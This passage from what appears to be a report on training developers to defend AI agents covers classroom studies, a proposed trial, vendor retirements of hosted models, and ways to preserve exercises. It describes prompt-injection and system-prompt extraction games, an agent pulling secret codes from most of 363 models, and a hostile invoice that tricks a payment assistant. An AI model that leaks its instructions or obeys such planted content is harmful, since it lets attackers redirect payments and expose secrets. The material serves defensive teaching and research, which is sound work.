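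In a classroom study on the related subject of secure programming, *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, Frazier and Damevski (2026) randomly assigned 71 undergraduates who had just finished a software project to one of two groups. One group saw their own code with a security flaw that an LLM had added, while the other saw the same type of flaw in a textbook-style example. All the students then filled in the same survey.

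In written comments, students described the flaws in their own code as more relevant, clearer and more engaging. But the groups' answers to the six survey questions about learning did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Students who saw their own code rated their ability to fix the flaw at 3.98 out of 5, against 3.73 for the others, and rated their confidence slightly lower, at 4.15 against 4.33. Students did not have to fix any flaws, so it is impossible to tell which group rated itself more accurately.

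The study was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. With two groups of about 35 students, a comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least two-thirds of a standard deviation. On this survey, that is roughly half a point, twice the gap in students' ratings of their ability to fix the flaw.

The result is slightly at odds with advice to employers from Geller, who reports that security awareness programmes work better when companies tailor them to their own business. That may well be true, and students' own code is only one kind of tailoring. But learners can find tailored material more engaging without learning more from it, and only a test of what they can do would show whether they had learned more.

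AI assistants make such a test harder to design. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a capture-the-flag contest in which teams use LLMs to solve ordinary security challenges. A correct flag doesn't show whether the person or the model found the answer, so teams must hand in their full conversations or the records of what their agents did. A team gets no points for a challenge if its record reaches the right flag without showing the steps that led there. Any course that grades trainees on captured flags now needs a similar rule.

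### Does the skill carry over to deployed systems?

Games tend to hide some of the difficulty of defending a real product. Tensor Trust's players could see at once which messages were attacks. The person responsible for a company's AI assistant usually has a long log in which nobody has marked the attacks, and may not know that there are any.

The closest evidence on what trained people do with real users comes from university teaching. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 87 educators who took an online course on using AI. The course covered what AI can and can't do, how to write prompts and how to judge a model's answers. As part of the course, the educators built 214 chatbots, 36 of which later served students or staff. Xiao and colleagues could read both the builders' test conversations and the 902 conversations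 that users later had with the chatbots.

For each chatbot, Xiao and colleagues listed the kinds of cooperative and adversarial use that came up after release. They found that builders had already tried 91% of the cooperative kinds but only six of the 23 adversarial cases, which included fishing for answers, getting the chatbot to write an assignment, and trying a jailbreak.

Users found weaknesses that builders had missed. Giving away answers made up 38% of the failures users met, but only 4% of those in the builders' own tests. In 92% of these cases, the chatbot's prompt already included a rule against giving direct answers. Most of the builders who wrote this rule had never tried to get the chatbot to break it.

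More testing did not help by itself either. Across the 36 chatbots, the number of test conversations had practically no relationship with the rate of failure after release (a correlation of 0.05). With so few chatbots, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but it makes sense that ten more friendly questions would reveal little about how a chatbot handles a hostile one.

This is a good argument for attack practice, but it doesn't prove that such practice works. The course didn't teach people to attack chatbots, and there was no test beforehand, so nobody knows whether it changed how the educators tested. The study does show that people can finish a sensible course on AI, know the risk, write the rule, and still not think like someone who wants to get round it. Attack exercises should help them think that way. Xiao and colleagues recommend listing the kinds of misuse that earlier users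 attempted and having trainees run at least one test conversation for each. The wholesaler could build such a list from its suppliers' past tricks.

More realistic targets may also help. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, participants sent messages to a simulated email assistant, trying to get past its defences and make it take an action its user hadn't requested. This assistant is much closer to a real product than a chatbot with a password is. But the contest only tested attacks and defences, so it can't show whether participants later built safer assistants.

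Realism matters for defenders because real attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper, found that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat most published defences. Knowing how to install a recommended filter or block last week's attack therefore soon goes out of date. Knowing how to restrict a payment tool should stay useful for longer, because the restriction doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. This suggests that some kinds of practice carry over better than others, but nobody has measured it.

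### A trial that would settle the question

Education researchers have already run suitable kinds of trials, though on a related skill, writing prompts, rather than on security. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026), students took a 15-minute test, then had either a 45-minute lesson on prompting or an ordinary computing lab, and then took a parallel version of the test. The lesson and the lab were the same length, which controlled for time spent learning. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a trial with four kinds of instruction in an introductory programming course. It tested students immediately and again about six weeks later, in the final exam, which is a way to check whether they retained what they learned.

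A trial of defence training could recruit software developers and randomly assign them to three groups with the same teacher and the same number of hours.

| Group | Training |
|---|---|
| Attack and repair | Attack simulated agents, repair them and test the repairs |
| Attack only | Spend all the time attacking the same agents |
| No practice | Study the same attacks and repairs through lectures and worked examples |

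The third group is there because almost any teaching would beat no teaching. An organisation needs to know whether a simulation is worth the trouble when it could hand out a good set of notes instead.

Each developer would get an hour to repair a vulnerable agent before the training. They would repair a second agent just after the training and a third, with a different job and model, six weeks later. The three could be the wholesaler's payment agent, a travel assistant and a staff helpdesk. Their order should vary at random, since some may be easier to repair than others.

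The researchers would then test each repaired agent against attacks from the training, attacks of kinds that nobody had met in the training, and skilled people with a fixed amount of time to look for a way in. The main result should be based on the attacks of new kinds. It is also better to use many different attacks a few times each than a small number of attacks hundreds of times, because the aim is to learn how the agent copes with attacks in general.

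The agents would also need a utility test. Those that fail it should stay in the results with the worst possible score, because leaving them out would spoil the comparison. If the training led more people to build overly strict defences, excluding their agents would hide that harm and keep only the stronger developers in that group. The scorers shouldn't know who had which training.

A separate task could test whether developers notice an attack. Each developer would read an unmarked log from an agent and pick out the suspicious entries, and the researchers would count missed attacks and false alarms. If developers may use AI assistants in any of the tests, everyone should have the same one, and the researchers should keep the full conversations, as Xi and colleagues do.

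The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For half a standard deviation, that is 63 people in each group, or 189 for all three. The test before the training can reduce this. If scores on it have a correlation of 0.6 with later scores, the number falls by 36%, to about 41 a group. A difference of only a fifth of a standard deviation would take 392 a group without the earlier test, but an effect that small might not justify the cost of the training anyway.

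Assigning whole classes to a type of training would be easier to organise but would require many more people, because classmates share a teacher and learn from each other. The number of people needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between classes. With classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.05, the study would need 2.2 times as many people.

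None of this would yet cover deployed systems. To do that, the researchers would have to return after perhaps six months and, with the employers' permission, test the assistants that the developers maintain at work. A large company could make this easier by training all its teams in a random order and comparing those already trained with those still waiting.

If the attack-and-repair group did better only against attacks from the training, the result would resemble Tensor Trust, where players fixed what they had seen. If the group also did better against new attacks and skilled human attackers, that would be the first good evidence of a general skill. Most platforms offer little or no repair, and the attack-only group's results would show whether they are leaving out the part of the training that helps defenders. If everyone also attacked an unfamiliar agent at the end, the researchers could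 compare how much each kind of training improves people's attacks with how much it improves their defences.

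## Why do training tools hosted by vendors stop working?

A trial like this would need its practice agents to behave the same way in the first week and at the test six weeks later. Agents that call a company's model may not behave the same way, because the company can withdraw the model, replace it, limit its use or sell the business. An ordinary course runs the same risk whenever an instructor reuses last term's exercise.

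### The end of GitHub Models

GitHub launched Season 4 of its Secure Code Game, which features an assistant called ProdBot, on 14 April 2026. ProdBot's replies came from GitHub Models, a service that gave developers free access to models from several companies. GitHub shut that service down 107 days after Season 4 launched.

| Date in 2026 | Days since launch | What GitHub did | Likely effect on a player |
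|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | 0 | Launched Season 4 | ProdBot answers |
| 16 June | 63 | Closed GitHub Models to new customers | Existing users carry on, but a newcomer may be unable to start |
| 1 July | 78 | Announced the closing date | None |
| 16 July | 93 | Interrupted the service | Errors for a short time |
| 23 July | 100 | Interrupted it again | Errors for a short time |
| 30 July | 107 | Closed the service to everyone | Errors, unless the game had moved to another model |

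In June, GitHub (2026) stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service and told existing customers that nothing would change for them yet. In a class later that month, some trainees might have been able to play while others couldn't. In July, GitHub interrupted the service in what it called "brownouts", which were meant to help developers prepare.

When the service closed, GitHub also stopped letting customers use their own API keys, so they could not keep using the service by paying another provider for the model (GitHub, 2026).

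It isn't clear whether GitHub moved Season 4 to a different service. The retirement notices don't mention the game, and a copy of GitHub Security Lab's documentation from 13 June doesn't name a model service. GitHub may have switched the game over before the closure, so the closure alone doesn't show that the game broke.

ProdBot still depended on GitHub Models after its code was published. Anyone could download the code under the MIT licence, but the download didn't include the model it calls. To get an old copy working again after 30 July, someone would have to choose another provider, get a key, change the address and model name in the code, and check that players could still solve all five levels.

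Players also begin by making their own copy of the project from a template, and GitHub doesn't update these copies automatically. Even if GitHub repaired the original in July, a copy an instructor made in May would still call the closed service.

Season 3, like the game's other AI season, depended on GitHub Models. The season grew out of HackMerlin, a password game by the developer Bartosz Gałek that called an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. GitHub used GitHub Models for Season 3 because access was already set up on its online machines, so players could start in under two minutes.

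Willison (2026) writes in *GitHub Models is now retired* that he learned of the closure on 9 August, ten days late, when an automated job failed. He had been using the service to summarise his research folders. The error message described GitHub Models as "temporarily unavailable" because of a scheduled brownout. A trainee who got that message from ProdBot would probably wait and try again, as GitHub advises players to do when they reach a usage limit.

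GitHub had already described the page for trying out models as a public preview and "subject to change" in its documentation, but few players are likely to read the documentation of a service that their game calls in the background.

### When the replacement is retired too

A provider can also retire a single model, meaning it stops serving that model after a given date. GitHub routinely retires models from Copilot, the coding assistant it suggested as one alternative to GitHub Models.

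On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September. It suggested Gemini 3.6 Flash as a replacement for Gemini 3.1 Pro and listed Claude Opus 4.7 among three possible replacements for two older Claude models. GitHub then scheduled Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 for withdrawal on 2 October, 31 days after the models they were supposed to replace. It withdrew MAI-Code-1-Flash, the suggested replacement for Raptor Mini, on 10 September, nine days after Raptor Mini was due to be removed.

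An instructor who built an exercise on Copilot and followed GitHub's suggestions could have used Gemini 3.1 Pro in August, Gemini 3.6 Flash in September and Gemini 3.8 Flash in October. Someone who had moved from the older Claude models straight to Claude Opus 5 would have avoided the second switch, but nothing in the July announcement showed that it was the safer choice. (These dates apply only to Copilot. The companies that made the models could go on serving them elsewhere.)

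The July announcement gave users 32 days' notice, which is reasonable for a programmer who can pick another model from a menu, but much less so for someone teaching a fifteen-week course. If the notice arrives on the first day, the model will be unavailable for more than ten weeks of the course.

If an environment's code specifies an exact model version, the provider rejects its requests after that version's retirement date, and the trainee gets an error or an assistant that never answers. If the operator has already switched to another model, the exercise still runs, but the trainee may not realise that the target has changed.

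### New owners, finished contests and dead links

Check Point (2025), a large security company, announced in September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera, the maker of Gandalf and Agent Breaker, and expected to complete the purchase by the end of that year. Gandalf still worked months later, according to the player's account from 23 June 2026.

Lakera's product names did change. At the time of the announcement, CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* listed the company's main products as Lakera Red and Lakera Guard. Check Point's version of the announcement now uses "Check Point AI Red Teaming" and "Check Point AI Agent Security" in their place. A student who looks up Lakera Guard, the filter on Agent Breaker's final level, may therefore find it under a name that isn't in her course notes.

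Check Point has a commercial reason to keep Gandalf open. It advertises the game's collection of more than 80 million attack patterns as a strength of the products it bought, and it needs players to keep that collection growing. But it did not commit in its announcement to keeping the game free or even available.

Lakera was one of several small AI security companies bought around then. CyberScoop lists three other purchases in the same month: F5 bought CalypsoAI, Cato Networks bought Aim Security, and Varonis bought SlashNext. A purchase can also lead to more practice material. CrowdStrike, for example, launched the Agents of Chaos competition after buying another such company, Pangea.

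Competitions have a planned end date. CrowdStrike scheduled Agents of Chaos to finish on 29 September 2026 but promised to keep the game playable afterwards. The Singapore round of SecDim's AI Wargame lasted four days in April. Trainees who arrive after a competition ends may find that registration is closed or the scoreboard is frozen. In an attack-defence exercise, they may get in but have no opponents, which removes most of the exercise even though the software still works.

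Links can also stop working even if the material still exists. GitHub shut down GitHub Classroom, a service that teachers used to hand out programming assignments, on 28 August 2026, close to the start of many autumn courses. The shutdown removed the website and the interfaces that other programs used to reach it. An assignment might still exist elsewhere on GitHub, but a student who followed an old Classroom link could easily conclude that it was gone. The same happens on a smaller scale whenever a company moves a page without redirecting the old address.

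### Quotas, bills and suspended accounts

Free access to a model usually comes with a quota. In April 2026, GitHub allowed users of the free Copilot plan 50 "premium" requests a month, and every chat message counted as one. GitHub has since changed its billing, but the old limit shows how quickly serious practice uses up a free allowance.

The trainee who repaired the wholesaler's payment agent ran 100 attacks and 50 honest cases on each of four versions, or 600 runs in total. At one premium request per run, she would have used up a full year's allowance. Agents normally call the model several times per run, so the actual number of requests would be higher.

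Open-source security tools often depend on a vendor's service too. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities* (2026) describes free audit software that a GitHub researcher used to look for flaws in Android apps. Anyone can download it, but running it requires a Copilot licence, and auditing one medium-sized program can use a large number of premium requests.

A *rate limit* restricts how many requests a user can make in a given time. GitHub says it has one because computing power is limited, demand can rise suddenly, and other users need fair access. A class of thirty people who all start attacking at the same time creates a sudden rise in demand. Some may get a message telling them to try later. Others may see the target stop replying in the middle of a long conversation, and if the environment doesn't save the conversation, they have to restart the attack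 from the beginning.

GitHub also uses rate limits to guard against abuse, and attack practice can look like abuse in a way that ordinary programming doesn't. The hostile invoice in a training exercise can match one in a real fraud word for word, so a provider that sees only the text can't reliably tell them apart. A filter on Microsoft's Azure service had already rejected one of Adversa AI's attempts on ProdBot. A provider can also suspend the account.

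It isn't clear how often providers suspend accounts over training exercises. A suspension would do the most harm in a course where everyone shares one account, because one trainee's attacks could cut off the whole class. The trainees would probably see an authentication error much like the one for an expired or mistyped key, so the instructor could spend the rest of the session checking the key.

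### Three services at 99.5%

A vendor-hosted exercise often needs several services at the same moment. Season 4 needed GitHub's sign-in system, an online machine to run the code, and a model to answer. Suppose that each of three such services is available 99.5% of the time and that their failures are independent. The chance that all three are available at a given moment is

0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.985,

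or 98.5%. In a 30-day month, a single service would be down for 3.6 hours in total, while at least one of the three would be down for about 10.7 hours.

The risk to a workshop is higher than the remaining 1.5%, because an outage can begin after the workshop does. On 26 May 2026, GitHub made a faulty change that removed many models from the list available in Copilot (GitHub, 2026). Engineers reversed the change within 24 minutes, but stored copies of the shortened list kept affecting users, and the incident lasted 85 minutes. About 5% of requests failed on average, which many users would not have noticed.

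If every outage were total and lasted 85 minutes, the chance that one of the three services failed at some point in a two-hour workshop would be roughly

3 × 0.005 × (1 + 120/85) ≈ 0.036.

That is about one workshop in 28. An instructor who teaches one every week should expect an interruption or two a year.

Real failures aren't fully independent. GitHub ran all the services that Season 4 needed, so one fault in its sign-in system could have stopped them all. When failures overlap, all three services work more of the time than they would if they failed independently, up to 99.5% if they always fail together. But overlapping failures make it harder to keep teaching during an outage, because no part of the exercise still works.

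This calculation covers breakdowns but not the retirement of a service. Even if GitHub Models ran perfectly until 29 July, any program that still called it would have failed from 30 July onwards.

### The game that loads but has changed

When the model behind an exercise changes, the exercise can become much easier or harder. This is harder for an instructor to notice than an error, because the page still opens, the chatbot still answers, and the scoreboard still works.

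*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) shows how much can depend on the model alone. The authors' project, Nevan, ran the same password game on 363 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Each model received the same system prompt, with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, even through translation, poetry or riddles. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code. An attack succeeded only if the model's reply contained an exact copy of the code.

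The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 346 models it could reach with text prompts, or about 86%. The other 50 replied but never revealed the code. It couldn't reach another 17 models, including some that produced only audio or required an age check and some that had already gone offline.

At one stage the agent worked alone for about five and a half hours and extracted 59 codes from models that had resisted earlier attacks. The researcher then steered it through the last 50 models one at a time, but it failed to extract their codes. A game built on one of those 50 models would be practically impossible for a trainee with an hour to play, even though its instructions, secret and scorer are the same as in a game she could win.

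Nevan can't show how much harder a particular change of model would make a game. Once a model leaked its code, it left the queue, so later attacks ran only against models that had withstood the earlier ones. A model also counted as beaten after a single leak, whether it leaked on the first message or the hundredth. Serpa and colleagues point out that the 50 models that never leaked may well have weaknesses the agent didn't find.

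Lakera's benchmark, b3, is better for comparing models because it sends each one the same attacks. Bazinska and colleagues tested more than 30 models with the 210 strongest attacks from the Agent Breaker beta. Models that reasoned before answering tended to be more secure, but larger models weren't reliably safer than smaller ones.

This makes it hard to predict what a replacement will do. Newer models are more likely to reason before they answer, so an exercise will probably become harder over time. But an instructor can't infer the change from the model's size or price, so she has to run the attacks to find out.

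A seemingly modest drop in an attack's success rate per attempt can ruin an exercise. If an attack works 20% of the time and each trainee gets ten independent attempts, about 27 in a class of 30 will succeed at least once. If a new model lowers the success rate to 2%, only five or six will. The instructor might reasonably attribute the difference to weaker students or a worse lecture than last year's.

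Defence exercises are equally prone to this mistake. Suppose a trainee repairs the wholesaler's assistant in the evening, and the provider replaces the model overnight. When her old attack fails the next morning, she credits her repair, although the attack might have failed without it. This is why Chen and colleagues checked whether Tensor Trust's attacks had also become less successful against other players.

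In some environments, the target changes without anybody editing a setting. If an exercise calls a model by a name ending in "latest", its target changes whenever the provider releases a newer version and moves the name to it. Serpa and colleagues removed 19 entries with such names from OpenRouter's catalogue because each duplicated a numbered version. They warn that even an ordinary model name may later refer to a different version.

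In other services, software picks the model for each request. In June, GitHub announced in *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026) that users of these two Copilot plans could no longer choose a model. According to Roboin Blog (2026), anyone who still wants to choose must pay for a higher plan or go elsewhere, such as directly to a model's provider. If a class practised injections on the student plan, two students could send identical text and get opposite results because different models had answered.

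### Why vendors withdraw what people are using

Someone has to pay for the computing time each message to a model uses. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per message, a game that receives 40 million messages, roughly the scale of Gandalf, would cost $40,000. Agent games cost more per attack because one message from the player can trigger several model calls, each of which may include a long context. The cost grows with the game's popularity, but a free game earns nothing from players to cover it.

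GitHub gave no reason for closing GitHub Models. Willison suspects that coding agents made free or subsidised access too expensive because they use so many tokens. His guess fits what GitHub has said about Copilot. Students on the free Copilot plan lost the choice of model, and GitHub's *Copilot Student GPT-5.3-Codex removal from model picker* (2026) presents automatic model selection as part of how the company keeps that plan fast and free.

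Old models also cost money to keep running. For a model to answer promptly, its provider has to keep its parameters loaded on expensive chips, even when few people are using it. Those chips could instead serve a newer model that thousands of customers want. Engineers also have to keep every old version working as the software around it changes. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of select Copilot models from Claude, OpenAI, and Gemini* (2025) says that GitHub retires older models in favour of newer, more capable ones to keep Copilot fast and of high quality, but it doesn't discuss these costs.

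Most customers benefit when a provider replaces an old model with a better one. A programmer usually wants the better model, and a business that runs a real payment assistant should want one that is harder to trick. Nevan's agent got the code out of three Gemini 2.5 models that were still available in October 2026, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models Lakera listed for Agent Breaker. Instructors may want to keep such a model because students can learn by tricking it. But if the provider keeps it available to everyone, some customers will keep building real applications on it.

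## How can a training programme keep working when a vendor withdraws a service?

An instructor can work out which parts of her exercise others could withdraw and keep her own copy of everything she is allowed to copy, though she can't make a provider keep serving a weak model.

### What an exercise depends on

The wholesaler exercise depends on at least seven things: the website where trainees play, the application's code, the packages the code needs, the model, the account that pays for the model, the scorer, and the instructor's notes. She should write down who can withdraw each one and how much notice they have promised. If she runs the exercise on a clean laptop and lists every outside address it contacts, she may find dependencies she has forgotten.

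Vendors' notice periods for retiring models vary a lot. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants. Anthropic, in *Model deprecations*, promises at least 60 days for publicly released models and warns that dates can differ on cloud platforms. DigitalOcean, which hosts other developers' models, normally gives 14 days, after which every request gets a "model not found" error. GitHub announced the end of GitHub Models 29 days ahead.

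A fifteen-week course lasts 105 days, so if notice arrived on the first day, only the six-month promise of these notice periods would cover the whole course. OpenAI also makes an exception for safety and compliance concerns, which may well apply to the easily tricked models that security instructors want. The notice periods cover only retirement, so a provider could tighten a filter or suspend an account with much less warning.

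Packages can disappear too. Bitnami, owned by the software company Broadcom, published free *container images*, snapshots of a program together with the other software it needs to run. In 2025 it decided to remove them from its public catalogue. According to Rueda Borrego (2025), in *How to prepare for the Bitnami Changes coming soon*, Bitnami postponed the deletion by a month, to 29 September, and scheduled temporary interruptions as a warning. It moved the old images to an unsupported "legacy" address that it doesn't plan to keep for long. Rueda Borrego advises people who still need the images to copy them to their own registry.

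A learner, gcem, soon asked in *Bitnami becoming a paid service* how the change would affect a lab in Chapter 8 of a Linux Foundation course. Someone replied that the lab could use other public containers, but that changing it was "somewhat of an involved process".

| What the exercise needs | Who can withdraw or change it | Notice to expect | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Its operator | Often none promised | A local version, or another exercise that teaches the same thing |
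| Application code | Its owner, or the site that hosts it | Often none promised | A full copy, with the licence |
| Packages and container images | Their publishers, or the registry that distributes them | Weeks, in Bitnami's case | The finished images, as files |
| Model | The provider | 14 days to six months | An open-weight model, and an account with a second provider |
| Account and key | The provider | Possibly none | A named contact who can restore access |
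| Scorer | The operator, and the provider of any model that acts as judge | As for the website or the model | The rules, with solutions that should pass and fail |
| Instructor's notes | The company that hosts them, or the colleague who wrote them | None, if the colleague leaves | Plain files stored with the code |

### Why the recipe isn't enough

Docker, a widely used container program, builds an image from a short text file called a *Dockerfile*, which contains instructions such as "start from this version of Linux" and "install these packages". An instructor might reasonably keep only the Dockerfile, since it is tiny and an image can take up gigabytes.

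Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, tested how well Docker images can be rebuilt from their recipes. All 5,298 recipes they tested had produced an image between July and October 2023, but less than two years later only 72% still did. They could compare 1,096 of the rebuilt images with the originals. Only 70 contained exactly the same package versions, and in half of the 1,096 at least 22.6% of the packages had changed. Relying on somebody else to store the image was no better, since 2,079 of the 3,620 published images they looked for were no longer accessible.

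The usual remedy is to fix software versions in the build recipe. The recipe lists each package by its exact version number and identifies the starting image by its *digest*, a string that Docker computes from the image's contents, instead of by a label such as "latest" that the publisher can reassign to a different image. Solarin's *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) gives a small example in which fixing both the versions and the timestamps makes two builds bit-for-bit identical. Identical builds are rare in practice. In a sample of 2,000 projects, 56% could be built, and only 2.7% of those came out identical when Solarin built them twice in a row.

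Identical bits matter for checking that nobody has tampered with an image, but a class needs much less. Many of the differences Solarin found were in timestamps, logs and caches, which no trainee would notice. The changed package versions in the other study are more worrying because they can alter how the application behaves. Pinning versions doesn't entirely prevent these changes. Malka and colleagues found that the recommended practices together explained only about 12% of the variation in how many packages changed.

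So an instructor should fix the versions, build the image once, check that the exercise works, and save the image to a file on a disk she controls. This takes some storage and perhaps an hour of work per exercise. An image works only on the type of processor it was built for, so a class whose laptops have different processors may need two.

Trainees should get the Docker images from the instructor instead of downloading them during the lesson. Docker allows people without an account 100 downloads every six hours from one internet address, and a whole classroom often shares one address. If thirty trainees each need four images, that is 120 downloads, and the last few trainees get an error. A free account raises the limit to 200 per user, but then every trainee has to sign up. Docker (2025) promises at least six months' notice before it enforces any new limits.

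Written instructions also need to state which software version they cover. Version 0.8.0 of Damn Vulnerable AI Agent changed the network ports its agents use, so trainees following a handout written for 0.7 will get no response at the ports it lists, even though the software is working.

### A model on the instructor's own disk

Once an instructor has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't remove it from her disk. She should store it with its licence and its *hash*, a short string computed from the file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so if the hash still matches next year, she has the same model. She should also keep the program that runs the model and its settings, including the temperature, because the same model can behave differently with a different program or settings.

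The main hardware requirement is memory. The parameters take up roughly

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with seven billion parameters, like the one in Basileak, needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Compressed to 4 bits, it needs about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, or 35 when compressed. Each conversation needs some additional memory, so thirty people sharing one machine need considerably more than one person. Compression also changes the model's answers slightly, so if trainees will attack the compressed copy, the instructor should test that copy.

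Computing for a local version may cost less than the labour of setting it up. Suppose thirty trainees each make 60 runs, with four model calls per run. At an invented price of 0.2 cents a call, the vendor's service would cost 14.40 euros for 7,200 calls. Renting a suitable machine to run the local version for four hours would cost 12 euros, at an invented 3 euros an hour. If someone spends two days setting up and testing the local version, their wages will be far higher than either figure. The local version therefore makes most sense for an exercise that the programme teaches many times, or for one whose failure would ruin a paid event.

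An easier precaution is to make the provider replaceable. The code should read the provider's address, the model's name and the key from one settings file, and send requests in a format that several providers accept. Many services and local model programs accept OpenAI's chat format. Switching then takes a minute if the programme already has a funded account with a second provider.

But the switch also changes the target, and the new model may write its tool calls in a format that the payment tool rejects. An instructor who hasn't tested the replacement may know that it responds to prompts, but not whether the exercise still works.

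### What recordings can and can't teach

When no model is available, trainees can still work with recorded sessions. For each run of the wholesaler exercise, the recording should include the system prompt, the invoice, every model output, every tool call with its result, and the ledger before and after. The instructor should record twenty runs of the same attack, including the failures, so that trainees don't think the attack always works.

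Trainees can search these logs for the attack, which is closer to an incident responder's job than most games are. They can also test some repairs without a model. For example, a trainee who adds a limit to the payment tool can send it the recorded call for 9,000 euros and see whether the tool rejects it.

She can't test a new system prompt in the same way, because the recorded outputs came from the old prompt and nobody knows what the model would have written after reading hers. For the same reason, she can't try an attack of her own. Even her test of the payment tool is incomplete, because a live agent might respond to a refusal by splitting the payment into smaller ones, and the recording doesn't include what would happen next. Recordings are good for teaching people to read an attack and limit its damage, but they don't let people practise developing one by trial and error.

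### Checking whether the exercise has changed

Before each course, the instructor should run the utility tests and a set of *reference attempts*, which are fixed attacks whose earlier success rates she knows. For the wholesaler, she could run the five hostile invoices 20 times each, along with the 50 honest cases. She should add a plain invoice for 9,000 euros that makes no false claims, since a successful attack with that invoice would suggest a fault in the scorer or the assistant. She should record the date, the model's exact version, the settings and the image's digest with the results.

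She also needs a rule for when to investigate, because results vary by chance. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 80%. If she investigates whenever it succeeds 12 times or fewer in 20, she will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. The rule detects a fall to 50% about 87% of the time, but a fall to 60% only 58% of the time. With ten different attacks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 28%, so she should repeat a suspicious result before acting on it.

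In an invented case, the reference attack on the wholesaler succeeds 16 times in 20 before the provider changes the model and 5 times in 20 afterwards. If the true success rate were the same both times, a gap this large would occur only about once in 800 comparisons. The rate did fall, by an estimated 55 percentage points (95% interval 24 to 73), and the new rate could plausibly be from 11% to 47%.

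She then looks at the utility tests, where the assistant handles 47 of 50 legitimate cases, against 48 before. If it had also stopped paying legitimate invoices, the likely cause would be a technical fault, such as payment calls in the wrong format, and she would need to fix the application. She reads the 15 failed runs and finds that the assistant opened the invoice each time, noticed the claim of prior approval, and sent the payment to a manager, so the new model is harder to fool.

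She has to decide whether to recalibrate the level or replace it. If a class of 30 trainees had all found the reference attack and had three attempts each, nearly all would have succeeded on the old model, but only about 17 would on the new one. Allowing ten attempts would raise that to about 28, or 21 if the attack's true success rate is at the bottom of the plausible range. The actual numbers would be lower, since trainees have to find the attack first.

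She should recalibrate the level, because the attack still works often enough to teach the lesson, and ten attempts also show trainees that an attacker can fail several times and still succeed. She changes the limit, adds a hint, and notes in the course record that scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. If the attack had worked once in 20 attempts, a limit of ten would have let only about 12 of the 30 succeed, and she would do better to replace the level or move it to a stored model. She should also replace it if it counts towards a grade that students in different terms share.

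She could instead write a stronger reference attack. If she tries ten versions five times each and keeps the one that scores best, that score will be partly due to luck, so she would need to run that version another 20 times before relying on its score.

### What people have managed to preserve

Tensor Trust is a good example of how publishing records preserves them for later study. Its researchers released the game's raw database, except for a little material that broke the game's terms. The database includes the text of each attack, the defence it met, the model's reply, the result and an anonymous identifier for each player. Chen and colleagues could still study the game in 2026 because this data had been released.

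They couldn't have repeated all of the attacks, though, because 13% of attacks on other players were against accounts guarded by Claude Instant, which Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* lists as retired on 6 November 2024. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic acknowledges that retirement limits research and commits to preserving its models' parameters. Anthropic could therefore bring a model back, but an instructor can't run it independently because only Anthropic has the parameters.

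Older security challenges are easier to revive because they usually contain their own target. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 658 challenges in containers, drawing on 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. They built the containers to train AI agents, but people could use them too. The challenges came from a teaching archive maintained by Arizona State University, and most involve cryptography or flaws in ordinary programs, not language models.

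Setting up one challenge by hand can take an expert up to an hour. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model write the setup recipes instead, and ran the process three times. Of the 658 challenges, 650 passed two automatic checks in all three runs: the container started without errors, and any service in it answered on the right port. The other eight failed in at least one run.

Those checks don't establish that a challenge can be solved. Zhuo and colleagues tested a tenth of the challenges by hand, and their AI agents later solved 274. The remaining 384 may be sound but difficult, or some may be broken in a way neither check would detect.

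The agents exposed four wrong answers in the original archive. They kept submitting the same flag, the archive kept rejecting it, and the researchers confirmed from other people's published solutions that the agents were right in cases such as a puzzle about a damaged PDF. A student who solved one of these would have been told she had failed. Zhuo and colleagues also left out 17 of the 300 challenges in two other collections because they couldn't set them up.

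For an instructor, the cheapest lesson from this is to store a complete working solution with every exercise and run it after every rebuild.

### What to ask for in a contract

A training organisation that pays for a platform can ask for better terms than a free user gets. It should ask for enough notice of a closure or a change of model to finish any course that has begun and prepare the next one. For a fifteen-week course, that means at least six months. A refund is welcome, but it doesn't give current students a platform to finish the course on.

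The organisation also needs the right to export its materials and keep using them after the contract ends. Exercise text is of little use without the code, the scorer's rules, the reference solutions and the trainees' records. The organisation should test the export in the first month by trying to run the exercise from it. If the vendor can't hand over its code for commercial reasons, the organisation should at least get logs it can use as recordings.

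The organisation should get written permission to send attack text, listing the accounts, dates and kinds of attack covered and naming a person who can restore a suspended account on the day of a class. It should also check who has given that permission, because a platform may pass every message to a model provider that has not agreed. Most schools have no bargaining power with a large model provider and will have to accept its standard terms, so a fallback matters more to them than the contract.

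### Hosted or local?

With a hosted tool, trainees open a web page and start, the operator repairs faults, and the target can use a current model. For a one-hour introduction, installing software on thirty laptops would be a poor use of time.

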